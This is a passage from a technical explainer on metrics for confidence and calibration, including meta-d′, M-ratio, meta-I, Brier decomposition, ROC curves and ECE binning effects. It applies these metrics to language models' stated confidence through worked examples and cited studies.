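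Suppose the model with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 says it is "sure" about 50% of its right answers and 18% of its wrong ones. These rates give an m of about 1.4 and a t of about 1. An ideal observer with the same d′ that was sure about 50% of its right answers would be sure about only 9% of its wrong ones.

The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, here 1.4/2 = 0.7. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as 70% "metacognitive efficiency", with 30% of the evidence used for the answers lost by the time the observer rates its confidence. Fleming illustrates this with a simulated observer whose d′ is 2. Adding noise only to the evidence used for the confidence ratings reduced the M-ratio to about 0.64 without changing d′.

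The correction matters when comparing language models. On the missing-word task, Servajean and Servajean found that GPT-5's d′ was more than double that of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp or Mistral-Medium-2508, but the differences in M-ratio were too small or uncertain for them to conclude that GPT-5 was meaningfully more efficient. Across their three tasks, all three models had M-ratios above 0.5 but below the ideal value of 1.

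An M-ratio can also exceed 1. People sometimes notice a mistake just after responding, for example, so their confidence can reflect information that came too late to affect the answer. But a high value doesn't always mean this has happened. Suppose the running example's 1,000 questions were all true-or-false and the sorting model favoured neither answer. Its accuracy of 80% would correspond to a d′ of 1.68. An ideal observer with that d′ and the same type 2 hit rate would give high confidence to 36% of its wrong answers, whereas the sorting model does so for 6%. The sorting model's meta-d′ would be about 3.25 and its M-ratio about 1.9.

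The sorting model could get this result without any extra insight. Its two groups of answers, with accuracies of 98% and 53%, look like a mixture of easy questions and near-guesses. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) considers an extreme version, an observer who knows some answers for certain and guesses the rest. This observer's confidence can carry more information than that of a standard ideal observer with the same accuracy. Rahnev warns that combining several levels of difficulty inflates measures of metacognition. Test sets for language models often mix easy and hard questions, so a high M-ratio may partly reflect the mixture.

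Meta-d′ also requires a task with two possible responses. Open questions have no d′ in this sense, so Cacioli rejects the M-ratio for them.

### When the two curves have different widths

The area under a type 2 ROC curve says nothing about the curve's shape, which can affect how useful a confidence signal is. Plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) gives the z-ROC. If confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers both follow bell curves, the z-ROC is a straight line. Its slope, s, is the standard deviation for wrong answers divided by the standard deviation for right ones. A slope of 1 means the two are equally spread out, and any other slope means they have unequal variance. A measure of sensitivity that allows for this is

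dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis.

Cacioli measured slopes for four small open models answering trivia questions, using token probabilities as the confidence signal. With the corrected labels for right and wrong answers, the slope was 0.78 for Mistral, 0.91 for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, 1.01 for Gemma 2 and 1.18 for the base version of Llama 3. The models ranked in the same order on a second set of questions. The lines were almost perfectly straight, so bell curves described this signal well. This doesn't contradict Fleming and Lau's objection to type 2 d′, because open questions have no two-way criterion that would cut the curves into tails.

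Suppose two confidence signals both have a dₐ of 1.2, and so a type 2 AUROC of 0.80, but slopes of 0.78 and 1.18. If an overseer sets a strict cutoff that lets through only 1% of wrong answers, 23% of right answers pass with the first signal and 8% with the second, so the first is better for picking out answers to trust. The second is better for picking out answers to reject. If the overseer instead discards the least confident answers, with a limit of losing 1% of the right ones, the second signal removes about 20% of the wrong answers and the first about 5%.

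### Measuring information instead

Dayan proposed a measure called metacognitive information, or meta-I. It is the mutual information between confidence and correctness, which is how much a confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. It doesn't require bell curves or a two-way choice.

meta-I = H(correct) − H(correct | confidence)

H(correct) is the entropy of the correctness labels, as in the logarithmic score but with base-2 logarithms, which give a result in bits. H(correct | confidence) is the average entropy that remains within the groups of answers at each confidence level. For the sorting model,

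meta-I = 0.722 − (0.6 × 0.141 + 0.4 × 0.997) = 0.238 bits.

This is the resolution term of its logarithmic score, 0.165, converted to bits. For the constant model, meta-I is 0.

In one of Dayan's examples, a person judged which way a faint pattern was tilted and was right on 855 of 998 trials. Of the answers given with high confidence, 98.8% were right, compared with 76.1% of the rest. The entropy of whether an answer was right was 0.593 bits before taking confidence into account. Knowing the person's confidence reduced it by 0.094 bits, and this reduction is meta-I.

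Like the area, meta-I depends on accuracy. It can't exceed the entropy of the correctness labels, which is small when nearly every answer is right. Dayan offers two corrections. The first divides meta-I by that entropy, giving the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. This is 33% for the sorting model and 16% for the person judging tilts. The second divides meta-I by the meta-I of an ideal observer with the same d′, so it again assumes bell curves. In the tilt experiment, the second ratio agreed closely with the M-ratio.

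Dayan prefers meta-I mainly because it reflects fine distinctions in confidence. A person who can tell answers with an 80–85% chance of being right from those with an 85–90% chance has more self-knowledge than someone who puts them all in one group. Extra confidence levels raise meta-I if the person uses them well, but have little direct effect on meta-d′. However, meta-I tends to be too high in small samples, because groups of answers differ in accuracy by chance. To correct for this, Cacioli shuffled the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times to estimate how much apparent information arises by chance, then subtracted that amount.

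According to *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, one advantage of meta-I is that it doesn't require ordered ratings. But because meta-I ignores order, it can't show whether a model is more confident in its worse answers, and neither can Murphy's resolution term. If the sorting model stated 90% for its better group of answers and 99% for its worse group, its meta-I would still be 0.238 bits, while its type 2 AUROC would fall from 0.8375 to 0.1625.

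### How the measures perform on human data

Researchers had mostly assumed that these measures worked as intended until Rahnev tested 17 of them on six large human datasets. All six came from experiments in which people made a two-choice visual judgement and rated their confidence.

Five of the 17 measures were traditional: meta-d′, type 2 AUROC, two kinds of correlation between confidence and correctness (gamma and phi), and the difference between average confidence in right and wrong answers. Ten more were made by taking each of these and either dividing it by the value expected from an ideal observer, as in the M-ratio, or subtracting that value. The last two, meta-noise and meta-uncertainty, come from models of how errors arise in confidence ratings. Meta-noise is the amount of random variation in a person's confidence cutoffs.

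Rahnev first checked that the measures respond to self-knowledge by lowering confidence by one point on some right answers and raising it by one point on some wrong ones. All 17 measures fell. In one dataset, altering 2%, 4% and 6% of the trials this way reduced average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98, 0.84 and 0.72. Most measures were about equally precise, but meta-uncertainty was much noisier than the rest.

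The measures differed more in whether they were also affected by things they aren't meant to measure. The table shows how selected measures changed when the task became easier, and when Rahnev recoded the same ratings to be higher overall. The figures are effect sizes in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. An ideal measure would have 0 in both columns.

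| Measure | Easier task | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 AUROC | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.61 |
| Phi | 1.34 | 0.81 |
| Difference in average confidence | 1.81 | 0.54 |
| M-ratio (meta-d′ / d′) | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| M-diff (meta-d′ − d′) | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Meta-uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.27 |

All five traditional measures rose steeply when the task became easier, as the theory predicts. Correcting for performance by division removed most of this effect, but subtraction overcorrected, so people appeared to have less self-knowledge on easier tasks. Rahnev advises against correcting by subtraction.

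The 0.51 for type 2 AUROC is more surprising, because Fleming and Lau describe the area as free of metacognitive bias in theory. Shifting every rating by the same amount would leave the area unchanged. But a rating scale is bounded, and Rahnev's recoding merged either the two highest or the two lowest levels, which removed the distinction between them. People lose distinctions in a similar way when they crowd their ratings at one end of a scale, and the area depends on which distinctions remain.

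None of the measures depended strongly on response bias, the preference for one answer over the other, but that test had only ten participants.

Rahnev measured split-half reliability, the correlation between scores from two halves of the same person's data. It averaged 0.86 across the measures with 100 trials in each half, but only 0.42 with 50. Test–retest reliability, which compares scores from different days, was much lower. For the M-ratio, it was 0.16 with 50 trials and only 0.42 with 400. The difference in average confidence had the highest test–retest reliability, at 0.75 with 400 trials, perhaps partly because it also reflects d′, whose own reliability was 0.84. These test–retest figures come from a single experiment with 70 participants.

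*Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) had found lower split-half reliability in a much larger and more varied collection of experiments, with 6,912 participants. For the M-ratio, the correlation between halves was at most about 0.6 with fewer than 400 trials per half. It reached about 0.7 with 400 to 600 trials and 0.85 with 600 to 800. (Guggenmos calls this "test-retest" reliability, but the two sets of trials came from the same data.) Rahnev, who analysed one condition at a time, attributes the gap to experiments in the larger collection that mixed different conditions. A typical test set for a language model is closer to those mixed experiments because it contains many kinds of questions.

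The M-ratio's reliability depends on accuracy as well as the number of trials. In Guggenmos's simulations with 400 to 600 trials, it was about 0.8 at 80% accuracy but only about 0.4 at 60%. A low d′ makes the ratio unstable because it means dividing by a number near zero. Even among participants with at least 400 trials and a d′ above 0.5, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. Reliability was also higher when people gave their answer and confidence together (0.83) than when they rated their confidence afterwards (0.51).

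Guggenmos found that the M-ratio still falls slightly as d′ rises, and Rahnev's later result agrees. A likely reason is that some noise enters only when people judge or report their confidence, which dividing by d′ doesn't properly correct for. Guggenmos and Wyart therefore recommend modelling the noise directly, and in their tests the estimates of metacognitive noise did not depend on performance.

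Rahnev agrees that such models should eventually replace the M-ratio, but still recommends it as the default because no other measure clearly did better overall. Rahnev advises using fairly easy tasks with a d′ above 1, a single level of difficulty and at least 100 trials per person, or 400 for comparing individuals. Scores can be unstable when a task is too easy, so Rahnev excluded participants who were right more than 95% of the time. Strong language models often exceed that level on older tests.

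## How are the two sets of measures related?

The forecasters' measures and the psychologists' measures both start from a count of right and wrong answers at each level of confidence. For the sorting model, the counts are:

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 588 | 12 | 600 |
| 90% | 212 | 188 | 400 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Dividing each count by 1,000 gives the joint distribution of confidence and correctness, which is the probability of each combination. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, proposed basing all verification on this distribution and described two ways to factor it:

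P(c, y) = P(y | c) × P(c)

P(c, y) = P(c | y) × P(y)

The first line is the calibration–refinement factorisation, or the table read by rows. It consists of the accuracy at each confidence level (98% and 53%) and the share of answers at each level (60% and 40%). ECE and Murphy's three terms use these numbers and the stated confidences.

The second line is the likelihood–base rate factorisation, which reads the table by columns. It consists of the distribution of confidence among right answers (73.5% at the higher level), the distribution among wrong answers (6% at the higher level) and the base rate of right answers (80%). The type 2 ROC curve depends on the two distributions but not on the base rate.

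Bob Glahn of the US National Weather Service called this perhaps the most important paper that Murphy coauthored. In *Discussion of Verification Concepts in Forecast Verification*, Glahn (2004) ranked the introduction of the ROC curve to meteorology as possibly second in influence. Ian Mason introduced the curve in the early 1980s, building on John Swets's work on signal detection.

Bayes' rule converts the columns into the rows. In terms of odds,

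P(right | c) / P(wrong | c) = [P(c | right) / P(c | wrong)] × [b / (1 − b)].

At 99% confidence, the ratio of the two spreads is 0.735/0.06 = 12.25. The base rate of 80% gives odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying these by the ratio gives odds of 49 to 1 that such an answer is right, or 98% accuracy. At 90% confidence, the ratio is 0.265/0.94 = 0.28, so the odds are 1.13 to 1 and the accuracy is 53%. The base rate and the two spreads are therefore enough to calculate the accuracy at every confidence level.

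### Changing the confidence labels

Suppose someone replaces every confidence value c with g(c), where g is strictly increasing, so that higher values stay higher.

The type 2 AUROC compares the confidence of each right answer with that of each wrong one. Applying g to the confidence values preserves the result of every comparison, including ties, so the area stays the same. The whole ROC curve also stays the same, because the answers above a cutoff t before the change are the ones above g(t) after it.

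Resolution depends only on the size and accuracy of each group of answers with the same confidence. Since g never gives two groups the same value, each group keeps the same answers and resolution doesn't change. The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate, so it doesn't change either. Any change in the Brier score must therefore come from the reliability term. The same argument applies to every strictly proper score, because Bröcker's general resolution term also depends only on the groups' sizes and accuracies.

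*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the true probability of an event is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One forecaster reports that probability exactly. Another divides it by four and adds 37.5 percentage points, so its forecasts range from 37.5% to 62.5%. Both have a resolution of 0.083 and an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, but the reliability term is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.047 for the second.

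Glahn considered this insensitivity to calibration a major deficiency of the ROC curve. A common reply is that users can recalibrate biased forecasts themselves. Glahn called that a dangerous game, because the provider may notice the same bias and correct it, which would make the user's own correction wrong.

Recalibration can also merge confidence levels, and then resolution may fall. Let two groups contain shares w₁ and w₂ of all answers, with accuracies a₁ and a₂. After merging, their accuracy is the weighted average a₁₂ = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂)/(w₁ + w₂). The loss of resolution is

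w₁(a₁ − b)² + w₂(a₂ − b)² − (w₁ + w₂)(a₁₂ − b)² = [w₁w₂/(w₁ + w₂)] × (a₁ − a₂)².

This is never negative, and it is zero only if the groups were equally accurate. For the sorting model's two groups, it is 0.24 × 0.45² = 0.0486, which is the model's entire resolution. Recalibration assigns the same new confidence to all answers that had the same old confidence, so it can keep or merge groups but can't split them, and therefore never adds resolution. Bröcker proves this for every strictly proper score, and the proof also covers new forecasts made by adding random noise to old ones.

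Merging affects the AUROC differently. It can even raise it, as in this hypothetical case:

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 85% | 270 | 30 | 90% |
| 60% | 60 | 140 | 30% |

Answers given at 95% confidence were right less often than those given at 85%. A standard recalibration method called isotonic regression merges neighbouring levels until accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Here it would give all 800 answers in these two levels a confidence of 83.75%. Resolution would fall slightly, from 0.0481 to 0.0462, but the type 2 AUROC would rise from 0.68 to 0.72, because right answers at 85% that had ranked below wrong answers at 95% would now tie with them, and a tie counts as half a correct ranking.

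On this data, relabelling the three levels separately as 80%, 90% and 30% would keep the full resolution and raise the area to 0.76. But reversals like this are often due to chance, in which case the new order wouldn't hold for other answers.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado state that recalibration preserves the ROC curve "up to ties" if it never reverses the order of two confidence levels. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that isotonic regression replaces the curve with the smallest concave curve on or above it. They recommend using this version to compare discrimination, since ROC curves from real data are almost never concave throughout.

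### Changing the base rate

Suppose the sorting model gave 99% confidence to the same 73.5% of its right answers and 6% of its wrong ones, but its overall accuracy were different. Bayes' rule gives the new accuracy at each level, and the other measures follow:

| | Accuracy 95% | Accuracy 80% | Accuracy 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct at 99% confidence | 99.6% | 98% | 92.5% |
| Share correct at 90% confidence | 84.3% | 53% | 22.0% |
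| Type 2 AUROC | 0.8375 | 0.8375 | 0.8375 |
| Resolution | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.119 |
| Resolution as a share of uncertainty | 10% | 30% | 48% |
| Meta-I (bits) | 0.071 | 0.238 | 0.389 |
| Meta-I as a share of entropy | 25% | 33% | 39% |

The AUROC is the same in every column because it depends only on the two spreads. Resolution is 24 times as high at 50% accuracy as at 95%, mostly because the uncertainty term is larger, so there is more variation in correctness for confidence to explain. Even as a share of the uncertainty term, though, resolution rises from 10% at 95% accuracy to 48% at 50%.

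Meta-I also depends on accuracy. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) divides meta-I by the entropy of correctness but warns that the result still isn't fully independent of accuracy, because accuracy also limits how much information confidence could carry and the division doesn't adjust for those limits.

Real forecasts can show the same separation between the two measures. CAWCR scored forecasts of rain and of a rarer category of rain:

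| Forecast | ROC area | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, 24 hours ahead | 0.857 | 0.060 | 0.179 |
| Rarer category, 24 hours ahead | 0.849 | 0.020 | 0.054 |
| Rain, 48 hours ahead | 0.767 | 0.036 | 0.187 |
| Rarer category, 48 hours ahead | 0.763 | 0.011 | 0.052 |

At both ranges, the rarer category has nearly the same ROC area as rain in general but only about a third of the resolution. Its uncertainty term is also about a third as large, so the lower resolution doesn't mean the forecasters were worse at predicting it. As a share of uncertainty, resolution is slightly higher for the rarer category (37% against 34% at 24 hours). When only the range changes, the base rate stays almost the same, and both measures show that the longer-range forecasts discriminate less well.

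This helps explain why the two measures often seem interchangeable. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared many forecasts of the same outcomes and found that the ROC area was strongly associated with resolution but only weakly with the Brier score. In Cacioli's study of four language models, accuracy on the trivia questions ranged only from 48% to 63%, so the entropy of correctness was almost the same across models, and type 2 AUROC and normalised meta-I ranked them identically. The two measures would be less likely to agree on the ranking of a model that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time.

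*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* shows that a calibration measure is independent of the base rate exactly when it depends only on the spread of confidence within right answers and within wrong answers. An example is the average squared error in each column of the table. For the sorting model, it is 0.003 for right answers and 0.820 for wrong ones. Weighting these by the base rate gives the Brier score:

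0.8 × 0.003 + 0.2 × 0.820 = 0.166.

At 50% accuracy, the same two errors would give a Brier score of 0.41.

However, a harder test can change the two spreads. Suppose the questions that the sorting model answers with 99% confidence made up 20% of the test instead of 60%, while accuracy at the two confidence levels stayed at 98% and 53%. Overall accuracy would fall to 62%. The gap between confidence and accuracy at each level would stay the same, but the type 2 AUROC would fall from 0.84 to 0.65. A drop in accuracy can therefore leave either the AUROC or the calibration at each level unchanged, depending on how it happens, and an evaluator who knows only that accuracy fell can't tell which to expect.

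### Where the two traditions meet

Resolution and meta-I come from different fields, but under the logarithmic score they are the same quantity. With wₖ for the share of answers in group k, the resolution term is

Σₖ wₖ [aₖ ln(aₖ/b) + (1 − aₖ) ln((1 − aₖ)/(1 − b))].

The product wₖaₖ is the probability that an answer is in group k and right, and wₖ(1 − aₖ) is the probability that it is in group k and wrong. Each fraction inside a logarithm is P(y | k)/P(y), which equals P(k, y)/(P(k)P(y)). The sum is therefore

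Σ P(k, y) ln [P(k, y) / (P(k)P(y))],

taken over all groups and both values of y. This is the definition of mutual information. Dayan's meta-I is the same quantity in bits, so dividing the resolution term by ln 2 gives meta-I. For the sorting model, 0.165/0.693 = 0.238 bits.

Mutual information is symmetric, so factorising by columns gives the same meta-I as the earlier calculation by rows. The column calculation takes the entropy of confidence and subtracts the entropy that remains once correctness is known, which gives 0.971 − 0.733 = 0.238 bits.

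Meteorologists arrived at this quantity independently of metacognition research. *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition* splits the logarithmic score into "information–theoretical twins" of the Brier score's three terms. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) describes resolution in general as the information content of forecasts, which is literally true under the logarithmic score. Dayan notes that this score underlies meta-I.

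The results about relabelling therefore also apply to a model's meta-I. Recalibration can't raise it, and merging confidence levels with different accuracies lowers it.

The Brier score's resolution also corresponds to a measure used in psychology, phi, which is the ordinary correlation between confidence and correctness. With two confidence levels, resolution divided by uncertainty equals phi squared. For the sorting model, that ratio is 0.0486/0.16, or 0.304, and phi is its square root, 0.55.

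### What crossing ROC curves imply

Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend examining forecasts with three graphs, which they call a triptych. The reliability diagram plots observed accuracy against stated confidence to show calibration. The ROC curve shows discrimination. The Murphy curve shows overall performance at every cutoff for accepting answers.

A Murphy curve plots a model's average penalty per answer against a confidence cutoff θ between 0 and 1. Answers with confidence above θ are accepted, and the rest are rejected. The penalty is 2θ for accepting a wrong answer and 2(1 − θ) for rejecting a right one, so lower is better. The area under the curve is the Brier score. Every other proper score is also a weighted combination of the curve's heights. The logarithmic score, for example, gives extra weight to cutoffs near 0 and 1. A model whose curve is never above another's is therefore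 at least as good on every proper score.

The curves for the constant model and the sorting model cross. The constant model's curve is lower for cutoffs between 80% and 90%, where all 200 of the sorting model's wrong answers are accepted because it is overconfident. The sorting model's curve is lower between 90% and 98%, and the constant model's is slightly lower again from 98% to 99%. The curves coincide elsewhere. After recalibration to 98% and 53%, the sorting model's curve is never above the constant model's.

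Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that if two forecasts of the same events are both calibrated, their ROC curves cross as many times as their Murphy curves do. If the ROC curves don't cross, the forecast with the higher curve is at least as good on every proper score; otherwise, each forecast does better on some proper scores.

The curves cross for the two calibrated models used earlier to illustrate the limits of resolution, one of which states 70% or 30% confidence and the other 90% or 40%.

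| | 70%/30% model | 90%/40% model |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 AUROC | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Resolution (Brier score) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Meta-I (bits) | 0.119 | 0.129 |

The 70%/30% model has the higher AUROC, the 90%/40% model has the higher meta-I, and their Brier scores are equal. Their ROC curves cross where the false-alarm rate is 20% and the hit rate is 47%. For the same share of wrong answers accepted, the 90%/40% model accepts more right answers at stricter cutoffs, and the 70%/30% model accepts more at looser ones. Which model discriminates better therefore depends on the cutoff and can't be determined from a single number.

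The theorem requires calibrated forecasts. With the models' confidences as stated, the sorting model's ROC curve lies above the constant model's everywhere except at the corners, but their Murphy curves cross. The theorem also concerns forecasts of the same events, so it fits a comparison of two confidence signals for the same answers, such as stated confidence and a probe. Two language models make different mistakes, but the proof uses only the base rate of the events, so the result extends to models with equal accuracy.

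Dimitriadis and colleagues apply the three graphs to one-day-ahead forecasts of solar flares, covering 577 days. Forecasts from the Korean Space Weather Agency were well calibrated, with a reliability term of 0.007, but had a resolution of only 0.035. Those from Trinity College Dublin had a higher resolution, 0.052, but were less well calibrated, with a reliability term of 0.034. The Korean forecasts had the better Brier score (0.184 against 0.193), but their logarithmic score was infinite. On the Murphy curves, the Dublin forecasts were better for cutoffs up to about 30% and the Korean ones for cutoffs above 50%. Recalibration could improve the Dublin forecasts, but it couldn't improve the Korean forecasts' poor discrimination.

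### Measures with no counterpart

None of Murphy's terms corrects for the observer's ability at the type 1 task, as the M-ratio does. The joint distribution of confidence and correctness doesn't show how much evidence the observer had. In Dayan's calculations, an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 has a meta-I of 0.052 bits, less than a quarter of the sorting model's. Resolution under the logarithmic score is equally low, although this observer uses all of its evidence and has an M-ratio of 1.

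Dayan also simulates an observer with the same d′ that receives weak extra evidence after answering. Its M-ratio is 1.7, well above the ideal observer's, but its confidence removes only 12% of the uncertainty about whether its answers are right. The ratio is high because it is measured relative to the observer's own weak performance on the task.

Estimating the M-ratio requires the true category behind each answer, which the table of confidence and correctness does not include. Cacioli's earlier analysis of open questions instead treated right and wrong answers as the two categories. Both d′ and meta-d′ then came from the same table, which forced their ratio to be close to 1. The small remaining differences between models followed the slope of the z-ROC almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.95), so they reflected the shape of the curve rather than how efficiently each model monitored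 itself.

Metacognitive bias has only a partial counterpart. If confidence is a probability, one can measure bias as average confidence minus accuracy, which is 15.4 percentage points for the sorting model. The reliability term is the square of this number plus the variance of the gap between confidence and accuracy across answers:

0.0548 = 0.0237 + 0.0311.

Subtracting 15.4 points from every confidence value would remove the bias but leave the variance. The model's confidence would then be 83.6% for answers that are right 98% of the time and 74.6% for answers that are right 53% of the time. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call a match between average confidence and average accuracy "global balance" and note that a simple correction like this can produce it without calibrating the model.

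## How do binning choices change the verdict on calibration?

ECE and Murphy's reliability term both depend on how one groups the answers. The sorting model has only two confidence levels, so its groups are obvious. Token probabilities may all differ across a whole test, so the evaluator has to choose the groups.

If every answer formed its own group, each group's accuracy would be 0% or 100%. A perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is always very close to 70% would then miss by 0.3 on its right answers and by 0.7 on its wrong ones, so its expected calibration error (ECE) would be 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Its reliability term would equal its Brier score, 0.21, and its resolution would be as high as possible. Evaluators therefore have to pool answers with similar confidence, or smooth over them.

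Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into intervals of the same length, such as ten intervals of ten percentage points. The boundaries are the same for every model, but a model that rarely reports confidence below 80% leaves most of the bins nearly empty. Equal-mass bins avoid this because the evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and splits them into groups of equal size. However, the boundaries then differ between models, and a single bin may stretch from 20% to 70%.

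The choice of bins can change a calibration graph a lot when data are scarce. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three graphs looked very different, and the one with ten bins had a sharp spike at about 25% that they attribute to overfitting.

### Noise that looks like miscalibration

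Suppose the model with confidence near 70% answers 300 questions, and an evaluator sorts them into 15 bins of 20. The model is right 70% of the time in the long run, but a particular bin might contain 12 right answers or 16. The accuracy in a bin of n answers has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/20) = 0.102.

For a bell curve, the average absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.08. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so the gaps can't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE of about 0.08.

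The reliability term squares the gaps, so its expected value is p(1 − p)/n = 0.0105 instead of 0. The same chance variation spreads the bins' accuracies around the overall accuracy, which gives an expected resolution of 0.0098, although this model's confidence is unrelated to which answers are right. The two errors nearly cancel in the Brier score because resolution is subtracted. The evaluator would get the right total but wrongly conclude that the model is slightly miscalibrated and can discriminate a little.

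The table gives the average values for this model with different numbers of bins. All of them should be 0.

| Equal-mass bins | ECE, 300 answers | Reliability, 300 answers | Resolution, 300 answers | ECE, 3,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.036 |

With ten times as many answers, the errors in reliability and resolution shrink to a tenth, but the error in ECE shrinks only to about a third. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore get an ECE of 0.08 on 300 answers, while the same ECE on 3,000 answers is good evidence of miscalibration. Comparing ECEs from tests of different sizes favours the model tested on more answers.

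### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Using fewer bins reduces noise but can hide real errors. Suppose a model gives half of its answers 82% confidence and gets 88% of them right, and gives the other half 98% confidence and gets 92% of them right. The model is underconfident in the first half and overconfident in the second. With ten equal-width bins, the halves fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.06. With five, both fall into the bin from 80% to 100%, where average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, and the ECE is 0.

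Merging bins can never raise ECE, because gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel if they are in opposite directions and leave ECE unchanged if they are in the same direction. The sorting model is overconfident at both of its confidence levels, so its ECE is 0.154 whether or not the levels share a bin. With unlimited data, binning could therefore make ECE too low but never too high. Noise in a limited sample also pushes ECE up, so a published value can be wrong in either direction.

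The best number of bins depends on the amount of data. For confidence that varies continuously, Dimitriadis and colleagues show that adding bins increases the error from noise but reduces the error from wide bins. The two are best balanced when the number of equal-mass bins is proportional to the cube root of the number of answers, so eight times as many answers justify twice as many bins. An evaluator who always uses ten bins will generally not reach the true calibration curve, however many answers there are.

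### Models that answer in round numbers

Stated percentages cause a different problem because models use so few of them. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models for a whole number from 0 to 100 after each answer, on three sets of questions. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42% of its answers, and 85% of those answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right.

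When the researchers changed the scale to run from 3 to 38, at least 58% of each model's reports were still multiples of five, although only seven of the 36 permitted numbers are.

When confidence comes in lumps like this, moving a bin boundary slightly can move hundreds of answers at once. Consider an invented model with 1,000 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 94% |
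| 95% | 400 | 95% |
| 100% | 300 | 96% |

With ten equal-width bins, a confidence of 90% lies on a boundary. If the program puts it in the upper bin, all the answers share one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is 0. If the program puts it in the lower bin, the ECE is 0.024. With 15 bins, no boundary falls on 90%, and the ECE is 0.024 under either rule.

Dai and Wang found that the number of bins also affected ECE for real models. They write that GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, but their table shows a 24% increase, from 0.082 to 0.102. Llama 4 Maverick's ECE rose from 0.115 to 0.145.

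They also tested other scales and concluded that asking for a number from 0 to 20 gives better calibration than 0 to 100, as well as more informative confidence. The order of the scales was the same with 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins. Equal-mass bins, however, remove almost all of the difference in calibration:

| Model (MMLU, 10 bins) | Scale | Equal-width ECE | Equal-mass ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
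| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

For both models, the advantage of the shorter scale shrinks from about 0.03 to 0.003. With 1,000 MMLU questions, noise alone could easily produce a difference of 0.003. The evidence that the shorter scale improves calibration on this test therefore depends on the equal-width figures.

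### How equal-mass bins split ties

Equal-mass bins can't work as described when many answers have the same confidence. Ten bins should each hold 10% of the answers, but the answers to which Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 would fill six bins and most of a seventh. The program has to split these answers between bins even though their confidence is identical.

Equal-mass binning, which puts the same number of answers in each bin, may have to split up answers with the same confidence. Splitting them at random adds noise. Suppose 500 answers have 95% confidence and exactly 475 of them are right. As one group, the gap between their confidence and accuracy is 0. Split at random into five bins of 100, they have an average gap of about 0.016. Splitting them by file order can be worse. If the file lists easy questions first, the bins will differ in accuracy because of that order, not the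 model's confidence. Keeping ties together avoids both problems, but then the bins no longer hold equal numbers of answers.

In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) show how much the type of bin can matter. They tested 22 models on labelling tasks such as identifying emotions or political ideology in text. The chat models stated their confidence from 0 to 100, while Jev, which is built to choose among listed options, returned its own confidence score. For seven of the models, the table shows each one's median ECE over 15 tasks.

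| Model | 10 equal-width bins | 15 equal-width bins | 20 equal-width bins | 15 equal-mass bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.055 | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.089 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.070 | 0.073 | 0.075 | 0.123 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.063 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.156 |
| Jev | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.160 | 0.154 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.165 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.209 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.198 | 0.269 |
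| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.235 | 0.233 |

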